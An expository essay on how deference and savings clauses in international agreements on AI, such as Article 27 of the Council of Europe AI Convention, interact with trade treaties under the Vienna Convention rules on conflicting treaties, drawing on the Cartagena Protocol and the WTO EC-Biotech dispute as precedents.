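# How deference and non-conflict clauses shape the strength of overlapping AI agreements

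## Overlapping AI agreements and the rules for treaties that conflict

Governments have made a growing number of international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019, and older treaties on trade and human rights already covered some of the same subjects. A government can therefore owe different duties to different partners over the same software. Treaty drafters try to manage the overlap with conflict clauses, which are provisions on how a treaty relates to other treaties or laws. Many of these clauses are deferential, meaning that they leave an earlier agreement untouched or let members of the European Union (EU) keep applying EU rules among themselves. Drafters also avoid conflicts less visibly, by tying a duty to each country's existing law or by leaving a sensitive subject out of the treaty. A common worry is that so much deference reduces an agreement to the lowest common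 denominator, where it requires no more than its least willing participant accepts. Whether that happens depends a good deal on the rules that would apply without a conflict clause.

### Which agreements cover AI

The treaty most directly about AI is the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), hereafter the Convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. It covers activities at any stage of an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It binds its Parties, the states or organisations that have consented to it and for which it is in force. Signing it is not enough to become a Party. The EU and eleven non-member states, including Japan, Mexico and the United States, took part in the negotiations, according to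 the Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), a commentary published with the text that aids interpretation but is not binding.

Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act, is a law and not a treaty. It applies directly in every EU member state and binds those who supply or use AI systems there, including suppliers based abroad. It bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk.

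Digital trade agreements cover cross-border data, software and online services, and bind the governments that join them. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore concluded in 2020, has an article on AI. Others, such as the agreement that Canada, Mexico and the United States signed in 2018, limit a government's power to demand a company's source code.

Most human rights treaties predate modern AI, but they govern how a state may treat people, whatever tools it uses. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 binds more than 170 states, and the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 binds every member of the Council of Europe. The preamble of the AI Convention names both, along with treaties on social rights, children, disability and data protection.

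Several further texts create no legal duties:

- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, adopted a recommendation in May 2019 that sets out principles for trustworthy AI and addresses the governments that endorse it.
- UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, addressed to its member states.
- The G7 group of large advanced economies issued guiding principles and a code of conduct in October 2023. They address the organisations that develop advanced AI, which may follow them or not.
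- The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI in March 2024, addressed to all UN members.

When a European bank buys credit-scoring software from a foreign developer, the AI Act regulates the software as high-risk. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges the state to protect the applicants' private life. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, where it is in force, obliges the state to deal with the software's risks, and its Explanatory Report gives decisions on creditworthiness as one example. A trade agreement with the developer's home country may limit what a regulator can ask to see. A supervisor who wants to inspect the scoring model has to satisfy all of these rules at once.

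The negotiators of the Convention knew about much of this overlap. The Explanatory Report lists the AI Act and the OECD, UNESCO and G7 texts among the instruments they took into account, but no trade agreement. The negotiators borrowed their definition of an AI system from the OECD's November 2023 revision, partly so that governments could apply different instruments coherently. The Explanatory Report also says that the Convention "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI systems, which is relevant to whether a trade agreement and an AI treaty have the same subject.

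### Five kinds of clause

Drafters have five main devices for managing such overlap. The Convention contains all of them. The examples in the table are invented.

| Clause | What it does | Invented example | Where the Convention has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings clause | Leaves rights and duties under other agreements intact | "Nothing in this treaty affects the Parties' duties under earlier trade agreements." | Article 27(1) |
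| Disconnection clause | Lets EU member states apply EU law, not the treaty, in their relations with one another | "Between themselves, EU member states shall follow EU law on AI." | Article 27(2) |
| Domestic-law wording | Ties a duty to what a state's own law already provides | "Each Party shall allow appeals against automated decisions, in accordance with its domestic law." | Articles 14(1) and 15(1), among others |
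| Carve-out | Removes a subject, an actor or an activity from the treaty's scope | "This treaty does not apply to AI systems that the police use." | Article 3(2) to 3(4) |
| Minimum-standard clause | Lets a Party protect people more than the treaty requires | "A Party may adopt stricter safeguards than those set out here." | Articles 21 and 22 |

A savings or disconnection clause determines which rules a state applies when two sets cover the same conduct. A carve-out prevents that overlap, so a treaty that excludes policing cannot conflict with other rules on policing, and there is no priority to settle. Domestic-law wording keeps the subject inside the treaty but lets the content of the duty vary by country. Unlike the other clauses, a minimum-standard clause protects a state that wants to do more than the treaty requires.

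### What makes an agreement strong

People call an agreement strong for at least three reasons, and a clause that weakens it in one respect may not weaken it in another.

A text is legally binding on a state if the state breaks international law by ignoring it. The Convention binds its Parties, but the UNESCO recommendation is not binding on any state. Obligations within a binding treaty also vary in strength. Under Article 9 of the Convention, each Party "shall adopt or maintain measures" to ensure accountability for the harm that AI systems do to human rights. Article 13 only calls upon each Party to enable, "as appropriate", controlled environments for testing new systems.

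Precision is how fully the text specifies what a state has to do. Article 12 calls for measures, as appropriate, to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. One government could pass a licensing statute and another could send a circular to its agencies. Both kinds of response are acceptable under the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, which lists guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures among the ways of complying.

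Depth is how much more a treaty makes states do than they would have done without it. It is the hardest of these qualities to observe, since it depends on a guess about what a government would otherwise have done, and it differs between countries. The phrase "adopt or maintain", which recurs throughout the Convention, lets a Party rely on laws it already had. The Explanatory Report also states that the Convention is not intended to create new human rights. The Convention may therefore be quite shallow for a state with a full set of AI laws. It is deeper for a state with no procedure for assessing the risks of AI systems, because Article 16 would require that state to establish one.

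A treaty can easily have some of these qualities without the others. A treaty that obliged every government to publish its AI strategy each January would be binding and precise, but it would change almost nothing if they all did so already. Domestic-law wording can leave a treaty fully binding while removing most of its depth. A carve-out for the armed forces does not make the duties of civilian ministries any less precise. A savings clause does not weaken a new agreement if the other agreement never conflicts with it.

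### The default rules in the Vienna Convention

When no clause settles a conflict between treaties, lawyers turn to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general law on how treaties work, in force since January 1980. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though *Resolving Treaty Conflicts* (Borgen, 2005) notes that American courts treat parts of it as authoritative. The convention applies to written treaties between states. The EU, which is not a state, may join the AI Convention, and a 1986 treaty with the same rules on conflicts covers agreements with international organisations.

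Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform. For example, if a treaty requires human review of automated welfare decisions, a government cannot excuse noncompliance by saying that its parliament never passed the necessary statute.

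Wording that defers to domestic law lets a government avoid Article 27 without breaching it. If a treaty requires human review "in accordance with domestic law" and domestic law grants none, the government can argue that it has not failed to perform any obligation and so needs no justification. How strong this argument is depends on the exact phrase and the rest of the treaty, but Article 27 alone does not defeat it.

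Article 30 is the main rule on conflicts. It deals with "successive treaties relating to the same subject-matter", and its outcome depends on who has joined what:

- Where a treaty specifies that it is subject to an earlier or later treaty, or that nobody should consider it incompatible with that treaty, the other treaty prevails (Article 30(2)).
- Where all parties to the earlier treaty have also joined the later one, the earlier treaty applies only as far as it is compatible with the later one (Article 30(3)).
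- Where only some of them have joined the later treaty, the later one still takes priority between states that belong to both (Article 30(4)(a)).
- Between a state that belongs to both treaties and a state that belongs to one, the treaty that they share governs (Article 30(4)(b)).

Article 30(2) gives a savings clause its force. The default favours the newer treaty, on the reasoning that states which make a new agreement mean to change the old one. A clause that defers to another treaty reverses this default. Such a clause may be only a short sentence near the end of a treaty that looks like a courtesy to existing agreements, but it may decide the outcome of a dispute.

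Under Article 59, a treaty ends if all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and either intend it to replace the old one or make the two impossible to apply together. Article 30(1) gives the UN Charter priority over the rules on conflicting treaties. Article 30(5) leaves open the question of responsibility, so a state that has made incompatible promises may still be responsible to the partner whose promise it breaks.

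Article 30 of the Vienna Convention applies only to treaties on the "same subject-matter", a term the Vienna Convention does not define. Borgen thinks that two trade agreements such as the North American Free Trade Agreement and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade would meet any reasonable test. Cases where trade rules meet environmental or human rights rules are harder, and they are also among the most important. AI treaties belong with these hard cases. Someone who wanted to keep Article 30 out of a dispute between a trade agreement and the AI Convention could cite the Explanatory Report's remark that the AI Convention does not address economic and market aspects. The other side could reply that both treaties regulate the same act, such as a regulator's demand to see source code, and that this is enough to give them the same subject-matter. The second reading seems more useful, though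 the text does not require it, because a test based on a treaty's general theme would seldom let Article 30 apply in the disputes that need it most.

Article 41 covers side agreements, in which two or more parties to a treaty change it between themselves alone. They may do so if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty neither provides for it nor prohibits it, the change must not affect the other parties' rights or the performance of their obligations, and it must not alter a provision if departing from that provision would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, meaning its basic aim. The parties making the change must normally also notify the others. A few states could use Article 41 to commit one another to stricter AI audits than a wider treaty requires. An agreement to skip the audits would be much less likely to meet the condition on object and purpose.

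All of these rules apply only when treaties conflict, but "conflict" has no generally accepted definition. Borgen describes a strict sense, in which two treaties conflict when a state cannot honour both at the same time. He gives the example of a state that promises one partner market access on terms as good as anyone's, then joins a regional bloc whose members must reserve the best terms for each other. In a broader sense, treaties conflict whenever one frustrates the purpose of the other. A trade rule that merely makes AI inspections expensive would conflict with an inspection agreement only in the broad sense.

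Interpretation often removes a conflict before anyone has to rank the treaties. Under Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must consider other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. A public safety exception in a trade agreement, read in light of an AI treaty, might therefore permit an inspection that seemed to breach the trade agreement. But because the rules must apply between the parties, a state that never joined the AI treaty can object that the treaty's rules do not apply in its relations with any other state.

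### The more specific rule and the 2006 fragmentation report

When two rules cover the same matter, lawyers can also prefer the more specific one, a principle known as *lex specialis* that the Vienna Convention does not spell out. The fullest official treatment is *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) by the International Law Commission, the UN expert body that prepared the Vienna Convention. The Commission set up a study group in 2002, amid concern that trade law, human rights law, environmental law and other specialisms were diverging. Martti Koskenniemi, who chaired the group when it finished in 2006, compiled a long analytical study, and the group as a whole agreed on 42 short conclusions.

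These conclusions are guidance, not law. The trade law blog post *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006) recorded that the full Commission "took note" of them and commended them to the UN General Assembly. According to a United Nations press account, a speaker in the Assembly's legal committee took from the work some hope that special rules were not displacing general ones as much as people had feared.

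The report treats fragmentation as a normal result of states pursuing different aims in different fields, rather than as a series of drafting mistakes. States often write new rules because they want to depart from the old ones. On this view, lawyers need an orderly way of relating the rules to one another. One rule may help to interpret another, so that both apply together, or the two may lead to incompatible results, so that someone has to choose between them. The report prefers the first relationship where the wording allows it. Under its principle of harmonisation, interpreters should read several rules on one issue, as far as possible, as a single set of compatible obligations.

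Article 31(3)(c) is one way to do that. The International Law Commission considered other treaties especially relevant when the parties to the treaty being interpreted have also joined them, or when they show what the parties commonly understood a term to mean. Later rules may also count if the concept is open or evolving, for instance because its meaning depends on technical developments. This gives the non-binding AI texts a modest legal use. An OECD recommendation is not a rule of international law, but when many governments have endorsed a definition there and then copied it into a treaty, it is decent evidence of what they take "artificial intelligence system" to mean.

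The preference for the specific rule has a milder and a stronger form. In the milder form, both rules apply, and the specific one is used to interpret the general one. The International Court of Justice took this approach in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It held that the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids the arbitrary taking of life, continues to apply in war, but that what counts as arbitrary in war depends on the more specialised law of armed conflict. In the stronger form, the specific rule sets the general one aside, though the general rule still fills any gaps the specific one leaves.

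According to the report, whether the more specific or the more recent rule prevails depends on context. The report also lists cases where the general rule should prevail, such as when the special rule would frustrate the general rule's purpose or harm third parties who benefit from it. A small group of peremptory rules, such as the bans on torture, slavery and genocide, prevails over any treaty.

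The specificity test is less helpful for AI than it looks, because opposing governments can each fairly describe the rule they prefer as the more specific one. A government defending an inspection would cite the AI treaty, which deals with a single technology, while a government opposing the inspection would cite the trade agreement's article on source code, which deals with a single act. The report's conclusions offer no way to choose between them except the instruction to look at the context.

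The International Law Commission found the later-treaty rule strongest between treaties that share institutions or pursue similar aims, such as two trade agreements. Between treaties from different fields, the date "would not necessarily express any presumption of priority", and states should try to accommodate both. Most AI disputes would arise between treaties from different fields, so Article 30 gives less guidance in those disputes. The report's footnotes cite *Slivenko* (2002), in which the European Court of Human Rights did not reason from dates in the ordinary way. Latvia had concluded a bilateral treaty with Russia before it ratified the European Convention on Human Rights. The court refused to let the bilateral treaty limit the convention, reasoning that a state that ratifies the convention undertakes to bring its law, including earlier treaties, into line with it.

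Because these rules leave so much uncertain, the report advises drafters to write conflict clauses. The clauses may not affect the rights of third parties. They should be as clear and specific as possible, refer to particular provisions, and not undermine the object and purpose of the treaty. Where appropriate, drafters should also link them to a means of settling disputes. The Commission deliberately did not address the related question of which court or body should decide when treaties from different fields conflict. The AI Convention has no court of its own. Under Article 29, its Parties settle disputes through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including their regular conference.

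Borgen, writing before the study group had finished its work, criticises the default rules more bluntly. In his view, the Vienna Convention does not describe how states handle conflicting treaties or give adequate guidance on how they should. States mostly settle these conflicts by bargaining, and power decides the outcome. But he finds that no single rule would be better. He would drop the same-subject test, read treaties more by their purposes, and ask states that ratify conflicting treaties to give assurances about which they intend to honour. Like the Commission, he also wants drafters to write more detailed clauses.

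### Three states and two treaties

In a hypothetical case, states A, B and C conclude a trade agreement in 2018 under which none of them may demand source code from another's companies as a condition of sale. In 2026 A and B, but not C, join an AI treaty that requires each of them to inspect the source code of every high-risk AI system before it goes on sale. The example assumes that both treaties count as having the same subject matter, that their difference of field does not displace the later-treaty rule, and that the trade agreement has no exception permitting the inspection.

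A hospital in state A wants to buy diagnostic software from a company in state B. Both states belong to both treaties, so the later one takes priority under Article 30(4)(a). A must therefore inspect the software, despite the earlier treaty's ban on demanding code.

The hospital then considers a rival product from a company in C. The only treaty that A and C share is the trade agreement, so it governs under Article 30(4)(b), and A may not demand the code. C keeps its rights under the trade agreement even though it has not joined the AI treaty, because under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent.

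A promised B that it would inspect every high-risk system on its market, including those from C. Inspecting C's software would break A's promise to C, but letting it through would break its promise to B. Article 30 determines which treaty governs each relationship, but it cancels neither promise. The International Law Commission concluded that no general rule can determine which treaty a state in A's position should carry out. A may negotiate its way out, perhaps by persuading C to join the AI treaty. Otherwise it has to choose which promise to break, and it may well consider which partner can penalize a breach. Trade agreements often provide for panels and retaliation, while B could ask for negotiations if the AI treaty resembled the Convention.

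Suppose the drafters had added one sentence to the AI treaty: "This treaty is subject to the Parties' obligations under existing trade agreements." Article 30(2) would then apply, and the result between A and B would reverse.

| | AI treaty without a conflict clause | AI treaty that yields to trade agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Software from B, sold in A | AI treaty governs; A must inspect | Trade agreement governs; A may not demand the code |
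| Software from C, sold in A | Trade agreement governs between A and C; A may not demand the code | No change |
| A's promises to B and C | Incompatible for software from C | Compatible |
| Software from A's own companies | A must inspect | A must inspect |

The clause resolves A's dilemma by limiting the duty to inspect to cases the trade ban does not cover, which here means A's own developers. But those developers are likely to complain that they face an inspection their foreign competitors avoid.

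A narrower clause could give up less by protecting only the rights of states outside the AI treaty. A would then inspect software from B but not from C. This arrangement is also more likely to be allowed under Article 41, since A and B would be changing the trade agreement between themselves without affecting C's rights. They would still have to notify C and show that the ban on demanding code was not essential to the trade agreement's basic aim.

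A and B cannot use the opposite clause to make the AI treaty override the trade agreement for everyone. Such a clause would only confirm the default between A and B, and it would have no effect against C. Within the limits of Article 41, a group of states can relax what its members owe one another, but it cannot reduce what they owe to a state outside the group. For drafters who want to spare their governments incompatible duties but cannot bring the outside state in, a clause that yields to the other agreement is much easier to write.

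Drafters can also avoid the clash by writing a vaguer duty. If the AI treaty requires "appropriate measures" to check high-risk systems and doesn't mention source code, A can test how the software from C performs on sample patients, leave the code closed, and comply with both treaties. The treaties then don't conflict in the strict sense, so no tribunal has to rank them. But the precise ban in the trade agreement still determines how A carries out its vaguer duty under the AI treaty.

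## Clauses that preserve earlier treaties, and what they did in environmental law

Article 27(1), the Convention's savings clause, allows two or more Parties that have "already concluded an agreement or treaty" on the Convention's subjects to keep applying that agreement (Council of Europe, 2024). They must do so in a manner "not inconsistent with the object and purpose of this Convention". How much freedom the clause leaves Parties therefore depends on where that limit lies and who decides whether a Party has crossed it. Governments have argued over similar clauses in environmental law since the 1990s, especially over trade in genetically modified crops, and their experience is the closest available guide.

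### What Article 27(1) covers and what it leaves open

The clause covers treaties and cases where Parties "have otherwise established relations" on the same matters, which could include a working arrangement between two regulators. It lets Parties keep the older agreement or drop it if they prefer the Convention.

Paragraph 146 of the Explanatory Report expressly includes "international trade agreements" among the earlier treaties that the Convention preserves, as long as they regulate AI activities within its scope. This weakens the argument that trade agreements and the Convention have different subjects, so Article 30 of the Vienna Convention would not apply to a dispute between them. The drafters had no reason to preserve trade agreements that could never deal with the same matters.

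The limit refers to Article 1, under which the Convention's purpose is to ensure that activities involving AI systems are fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An earlier trade agreement might stop regulators from demanding source code. Applying that ban seems compatible with the Convention's purpose if a supervisor can still test a system and obtain its records. But if the ban left the supervisor unable to examine software that ranks asylum claims, a Party could fairly argue that applying it was incompatible, because Article 26 requires oversight bodies to have the powers they need.

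The Explanatory Report words the limit differently. Under its wording, Parties "cannot have obligations that would defeat" the treaty's object and purpose. An obligation can be inconsistent with a purpose without defeating it, so a government defending a trade rule would prefer this wording. But this wording is stricter in one respect, because it covers the obligations a Party has and not just how the Party applies them. The treaty text prevails over the report.

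The clause also leaves unclear whether one Party can rely on it against the other's wishes. It entitles Parties with an earlier agreement to apply that agreement, but the word "they" in the clause could mean each Party separately or both acting together. If each Party can act alone, an exporting country can insist on the trade agreement when the importing country would rather follow the Convention. If both must agree, the clause only confirms what two willing governments could probably have arranged anyway.

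The words "already concluded" exclude agreements made after the Convention, though the negotiators had considered including them. A first draft from June 2022 also covered agreements the Parties might make "in future", provided that these respected the Convention's objective and principles (Council of Europe, 2022). A January 2023 draft kept that wording (Council of Europe, 2023), but the July 2023 draft omitted the clause. It returned in the December 2023 draft, in the square brackets that mark unsettled text, but covered only earlier treaties and set no limit. The final version restored a limit but still left out future agreements.

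The more cautious inference from this history is that the Vienna Convention's default rules apply, including its limits on side agreements. This reading seems better because removing a special rule normally leaves the general one in place, though a lawyer could instead infer that Parties may not use later agreements to depart from the Convention. Under either reading, it is unclear whether "already" refers to the date of the Convention's adoption, of its entry into force, or of a particular Party's ratification. It is also unclear how to treat an old trade agreement to which governments add a chapter on AI next year.

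The clause also does little for a Party that has made promises to a non-Party, because it applies to agreements between "two or more Parties". It covers a large trade agreement between those members that have joined the Convention, but not a treaty between one Party and one non-Party. The non-Party keeps its rights under such a treaty anyway, but the clause does not allow the Party to put that treaty first. State A in the earlier example would still have to break its promise to B or its promise to C.

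The Convention has no court to decide whether a Party has crossed the limit. Its Conference of the Parties can recommend an interpretation, which Parties should consider in good faith, but according to the Explanatory Report it is not binding. The January 2023 draft listed arbitration and the International Court of Justice as options, but both required the consent of the Parties concerned, so deleting them later made less difference than it might seem. Under many trade agreements, by contrast, a government can start a case without the other side's consent. The first tribunal to consider Article 27(1) could therefore easily be a trade panel, whose main job is to apply the trade agreement.

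### Four precedents, from the least to the most deferential

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on conserving species and ecosystems, defers the least. Article 22 leaves existing rights and obligations alone, except where exercising them "would cause a serious damage or threat to biological diversity". Two states can keep using an old fishing agreement until the fishing does serious harm, at which point the newer treaty takes priority. The AI Convention's clause has a similar structure, but its exception depends on the convention's purpose rather than on damage. Biologists can gather evidence on whether a fishery endangers a species, but it is harder to say what evidence would show that a trade rule is inconsistent with a general commitment to human rights.

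The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted under the Biological Diversity Convention in January 2000, regulates international movements of living modified organisms, such as seeds that carry genes from another species. Its savings clause is in the preamble and has no exception for serious damage. Under one recital, or preamble paragraph, the Protocol "shall not be interpreted as implying a change" in existing rights and obligations. The next recital adds that this "is not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements". Lawyers have disagreed about whether both can be true.

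UNESCO's 2005 convention on the diversity of cultural expressions covers films, broadcasting, books and similar goods, but its drafters faced the same problem with trade law as the drafters of environmental treaties. They moved both ideas into a binding article. Under Article 20(2), nothing in the convention modifies the Parties' rights and obligations under "any other treaties", which covers later treaties as well as earlier ones. In return, Article 20(1) provides that Parties act "without subordinating this Convention to any other treaty". They must take the convention into account when they interpret other treaties and when they take on new obligations. The AI Convention's savings clause places no such duty on a Party negotiating a new trade agreement.

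The 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, goes furthest. Under Article 5(2), Parties must interpret and apply it in a way that "does not undermine relevant legal instruments and frameworks", or the global, regional and sectoral bodies that already have a role there, such as regional fisheries organisations and the UN's shipping agency. Because these bodies keep making decisions, the clause also defers to rules not yet written. The agreement's conference can create protected areas, and it can recommend that another body adopt measures that fall within that body's field.

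The high seas agreement does not define "undermine". If the word means intruding on another body's mandate, the conference must leave fishing limits alone even where the fisheries organisation has done nothing. If it means making the other body's work less effective, the conference might be able to adopt strict protection alongside weak fishing rules.

| Clause | What it preserves | What limits or balances it |
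|---|---|---|
| Biological Diversity Convention, Article 22 | Existing agreements | An exception for serious damage or threat to biodiversity |
| AI Convention, Article 27(1) | Earlier agreements between Parties, including trade agreements | Consistency with the Convention's object and purpose |
| Cartagena Protocol, preamble | Existing agreements | A denial that the Protocol is subordinate |
| UNESCO 2005 convention, Article 20 | All other treaties, earlier or later | A duty to consider the convention when reading or making other treaties |
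| High seas agreement, Article 5(2) | Other instruments and the work of existing bodies | A duty to promote coherence, and the open meaning of "undermine" |

### How negotiators reached the Cartagena recitals

*Treaties in Collision* (Saffrin 2003) gives a detailed account of the Cartagena negotiation. Saffrin was legal counsel to the United States delegation and defends its position, so the account of the other side's motives should be read with some caution.

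The Protocol's core is a consent procedure. The exporter must seek the importing country's agreement before the first shipment of a modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. The importing country bases its decision on a scientific risk assessment, but it may restrict the organism to avoid possible harm even if the science is uncertain.

A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health already applied to many of the same restrictions. It requires governments to base them on scientific evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, governments may act provisionally, but they must seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Protocol's wording on uncertainty does not require either step. Without a savings clause, an importing country might have argued that the newer, looser rule had replaced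 the older one.

Governments divided into three camps. The Miami Group of major agricultural exporters (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay) wanted a clear statement that existing rights and obligations would continue. The EU argued most firmly for omitting any such statement, which would have let the Protocol prevail over earlier agreements in a conflict. Most developing countries accepted a compromise from the chairman of the talks, which copied the Biological Diversity Convention's exception for serious damage.

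The United States gave two reasons for its demand. The first was that biotechnology affects medicine, food, forestry and weapons, so negotiators struggling to write one set of rules might accidentally change others, including the treaties on biological weapons and plant pests. It also feared that governments would use the Protocol as a pretext for protecting their own farmers and companies. The first concern had little influence on the talks. According to Saffrin, negotiators did not examine whether a savings clause would serve their interests under the weapons treaties. The law of the sea did get its own protective clause, largely through British efforts, and mainly because negotiators could copy wording from an earlier treaty on hazardous waste.

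The second concern had a stronger basis. The EU had suspended approvals of new genetically modified crops in March 1998, and American maize exports to the EU fell by more than 90 percent that year. In January 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body had ruled against a European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle because the EU had not based the ban on a risk assessment. It held that a general appeal to precaution could not excuse this. The ruling was unpopular in Europe, where mad cow disease had already damaged trust in regulators and in science. This left European negotiators less room to compromise, and the Americans suspected them of trying to reverse the ruling by treaty.

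In the formal sessions, almost everyone agreed that the Protocol should not change obligations under other agreements. The EU objected to writing this down, saying it was unnecessary and would rank environmental treaties below trade treaties. Saffrin reports that a few countries privately admitted hoping the Protocol would give them a way around some WTO rules. If that is right, the dispute was more than symbolic, because those countries would have benefited from the ambiguity of a Protocol that didn't address the question.

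The talks were due to end in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but they collapsed, partly over the savings clause. The Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals already contained a possible solution. Its negotiators had overcome the same impasse five months earlier with three recitals stating that trade and environmental policies should support each other, that the treaty changed no existing rights or obligations, and that this created no hierarchy between treaties. The formula attracted little interest in Cartagena. Midway through the final round in Montreal in January 2000, the chair of the group working on the issue proposed it again. The EU resisted at first but accepted it in the last hours, and more than 130 countries then adopted the Protocol.

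Each side got a sentence it wanted, and commentators disagreed about the result. Some thought the wording hid differences that the negotiators had not resolved. Others thought the denial of subordination cancelled the savings clause, so the Protocol would prevail as the later treaty. Saffrin rejects both views, arguing that the clause's position in the preamble makes no difference because the Vienna Convention treats a preamble as part of the text and does not specify where a savings clause must go. Saffrin also argues that interpreters should avoid readings that leave a provision with no meaning, and the savings clause would have none if the next recital cancelled it. To "subordinate" a treaty is to give it a lower rank, which a treaty does not need in order to preserve earlier obligations.

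This is the most convincing reading of the savings clause, but it gives the recital on subordination almost no legal effect. The rule against treating provisions as meaningless should apply to that recital too. One way to give effect to both is to leave existing WTO obligations in place but interpret them in light of the Protocol where their wording is open. The International Law Commission recommended a similar approach for treaties in general. Whatever the right reading, negotiators of a 2001 treaty on plant genetic resources copied all three recitals.

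### What the WTO panel did with the Protocol

A test came when the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO case against the EU, then litigating as the European Communities, over its treatment of genetically modified crops. They challenged the EU's general suspension of approvals, its delays in approving particular products, and member states' bans on products the EU had already approved. The WTO set up the panel on 29 August 2003, thirteen days before the Protocol entered into force.

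According to *The WTO'S Use of Relevant Rules of International Law* (2008), the EU asked the panel to interpret WTO rules consistently with the Protocol and the Biological Diversity Convention, not to apply the Protocol in place of WTO law. The EU based this request on the Vienna Convention's rule that interpreters consider other international law applicable between the parties.

In its 2006 report, known as *EC–Biotech*, the panel declined to consider the Protocol and concluded that it did not have to. None of the three complainants had joined the Protocol, according to *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a note from the American Society of International Law. The panel's reasoning was broader than the facts required. It took "the parties" to mean all the parties to the treaty under interpretation, in this case every member of the WTO, so an outside treaty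 would count only if all of them had joined it.

Critics found this test nearly unusable. *The WTO'S Use of Relevant Rules of International Law* points out that some WTO members are customs territories that cannot join treaties like the Biological Diversity Convention, so the test might permanently exclude such treaties. The International Law Commission's fragmentation study objected that the panel had kept WTO law consistent by sacrificing consistency across the wider treaty system. The study preferred to let a tribunal refer to another treaty if all the states in the dispute had joined it. But the EU would have lost the point under that test too, because its opponents had not joined the Protocol.

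The panel still accepted that a treaty could help to show what a word means, much as a dictionary does, even if the disputing states had not joined it. According to the blog post *WTO and MEAs* (2007), the panel also said that if an outside treaty did apply, the panel would choose the permissible reading of a WTO agreement that was "more in accord with other applicable rules of international law". It added that under a duty to take a treaty into account, "no particular outcome is prescribed". The case summary *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* lists no report from the Appellate Body, the WTO's higher tribunal, so that body never reviewed this reasoning in the case.

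The EU lost on narrower grounds than the publicity suggested. The panel found that the suspension had unduly delayed the handling of applications, but rejected many of the complainants' other claims. According to the WTO (2006), the national bans failed because the governments had not based them on adequate risk assessments. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, summarized the panel as finding that each type of measure broke WTO rules in at least some respects. A brief from the Oakland Institute, a campaigning research group, stressed that the complainants had not challenged the EU's biosafety law itself, which still allowed bans on particular products.

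The savings clause did not affect this outcome. The complainants had not joined the Protocol, so they would have kept their WTO rights even if the preamble had given the Protocol priority. Saffrin had already noted before the case began that dealings with the United States would follow WTO rules "regardless of any savings clause". Even if the Protocol had applied, it might not have saved the national bans, because it also requires a scientific risk assessment.

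### Whether trade law wins by default

Savings clauses arguably let trade law prevail by default. They favour the earlier treaty, which is often a trade agreement, and trade agreements also tend to have working tribunals. Saffrin expected any dispute over the Cartagena recitals to reach a WTO panel, and thought the panel would probably consider WTO obligations worth keeping. At the time of writing, no government had used the dispute procedures of the Biological Diversity Convention or of the main treaties on ozone and hazardous waste.

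But most of that advantage would exist without the clause. *EC–Biotech* shows how much depends on membership and on which tribunal hears the case. The history of older environmental treaties is also hard to fit into the argument. The treaties on endangered species, ozone and hazardous waste all predate the WTO agreements of 1994, so the later-treaty rule favoured trade law in any conflict. Saffrin found that no government had challenged these treaties at the WTO, and that records of their meetings showed no sign of reduced activity. Governments may still have avoided some measures for fear of a trade case, which the records would not show.

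Trade tribunals do not always rule for the exporter. The Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos as a health measure. Australia defended its ban on fresh salmon imports as protection against fish diseases, but the Appellate Body rejected it, partly because Australia tolerated comparable risks from imported bait and ornamental fish.

The rival view is that the clauses secured participation and left the substantive duties intact. The Cartagena record supports the claim about duties quite well, since the consent procedure, the risk assessments and the shipping documents all survived the compromise. Its support for the claim about participation is weaker. The recitals helped to secure the adoption of a text that had failed a year earlier, and by July 2007 the Protocol had 141 parties. But at least three of the six Miami Group states, which had insisted on the savings clause, agreed to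 the text in return for it and had still not become parties when the panel decided *EC–Biotech*. The United States could not have joined without first ratifying the Biological Diversity Convention.

The savings clause may have weakened the Protocol in a way that neither view emphasises, by limiting what it permits states to do. The Protocol combines duties, such as assessing risks, with permissions, such as restricting an organism when the science is uncertain. A state can usually carry out the duties without breaching WTO rules. The clause matters more for the permissions, because it confirms that a state may use them only within the limits of its earlier agreements. An importing country that restricts a crop as a precaution must therefore still look for more evidence and review the restriction. Saffrin thinks this would be so even without the clause, since a state should use its discretion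 in ways that respect all its treaties, but the clause at least rules out the opposite argument.

The AI Convention has the same combination. Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, but leaves the decision to the Party. Suppose a Party bans software that infers emotions from faces after its assessment, and an exporting Party objects under an older trade agreement. Article 27(1) gives the exporter an argument against the ban but does not affect the duty to assess. To answer that argument, the importer would have to show that applying the trade agreement in this way is inconsistent with the Convention's object and purpose.

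The AI Convention could carry more weight in such a dispute than the Protocol did in *EC–Biotech*. At the WTO, the panel's test would exclude the Convention until every WTO member had joined it. Under a trade agreement among three countries, only those three would have to be Parties. If they were, the importer could insist that the tribunal consider the Convention, and the tribunal would have to consider all of it, including Article 27(1).

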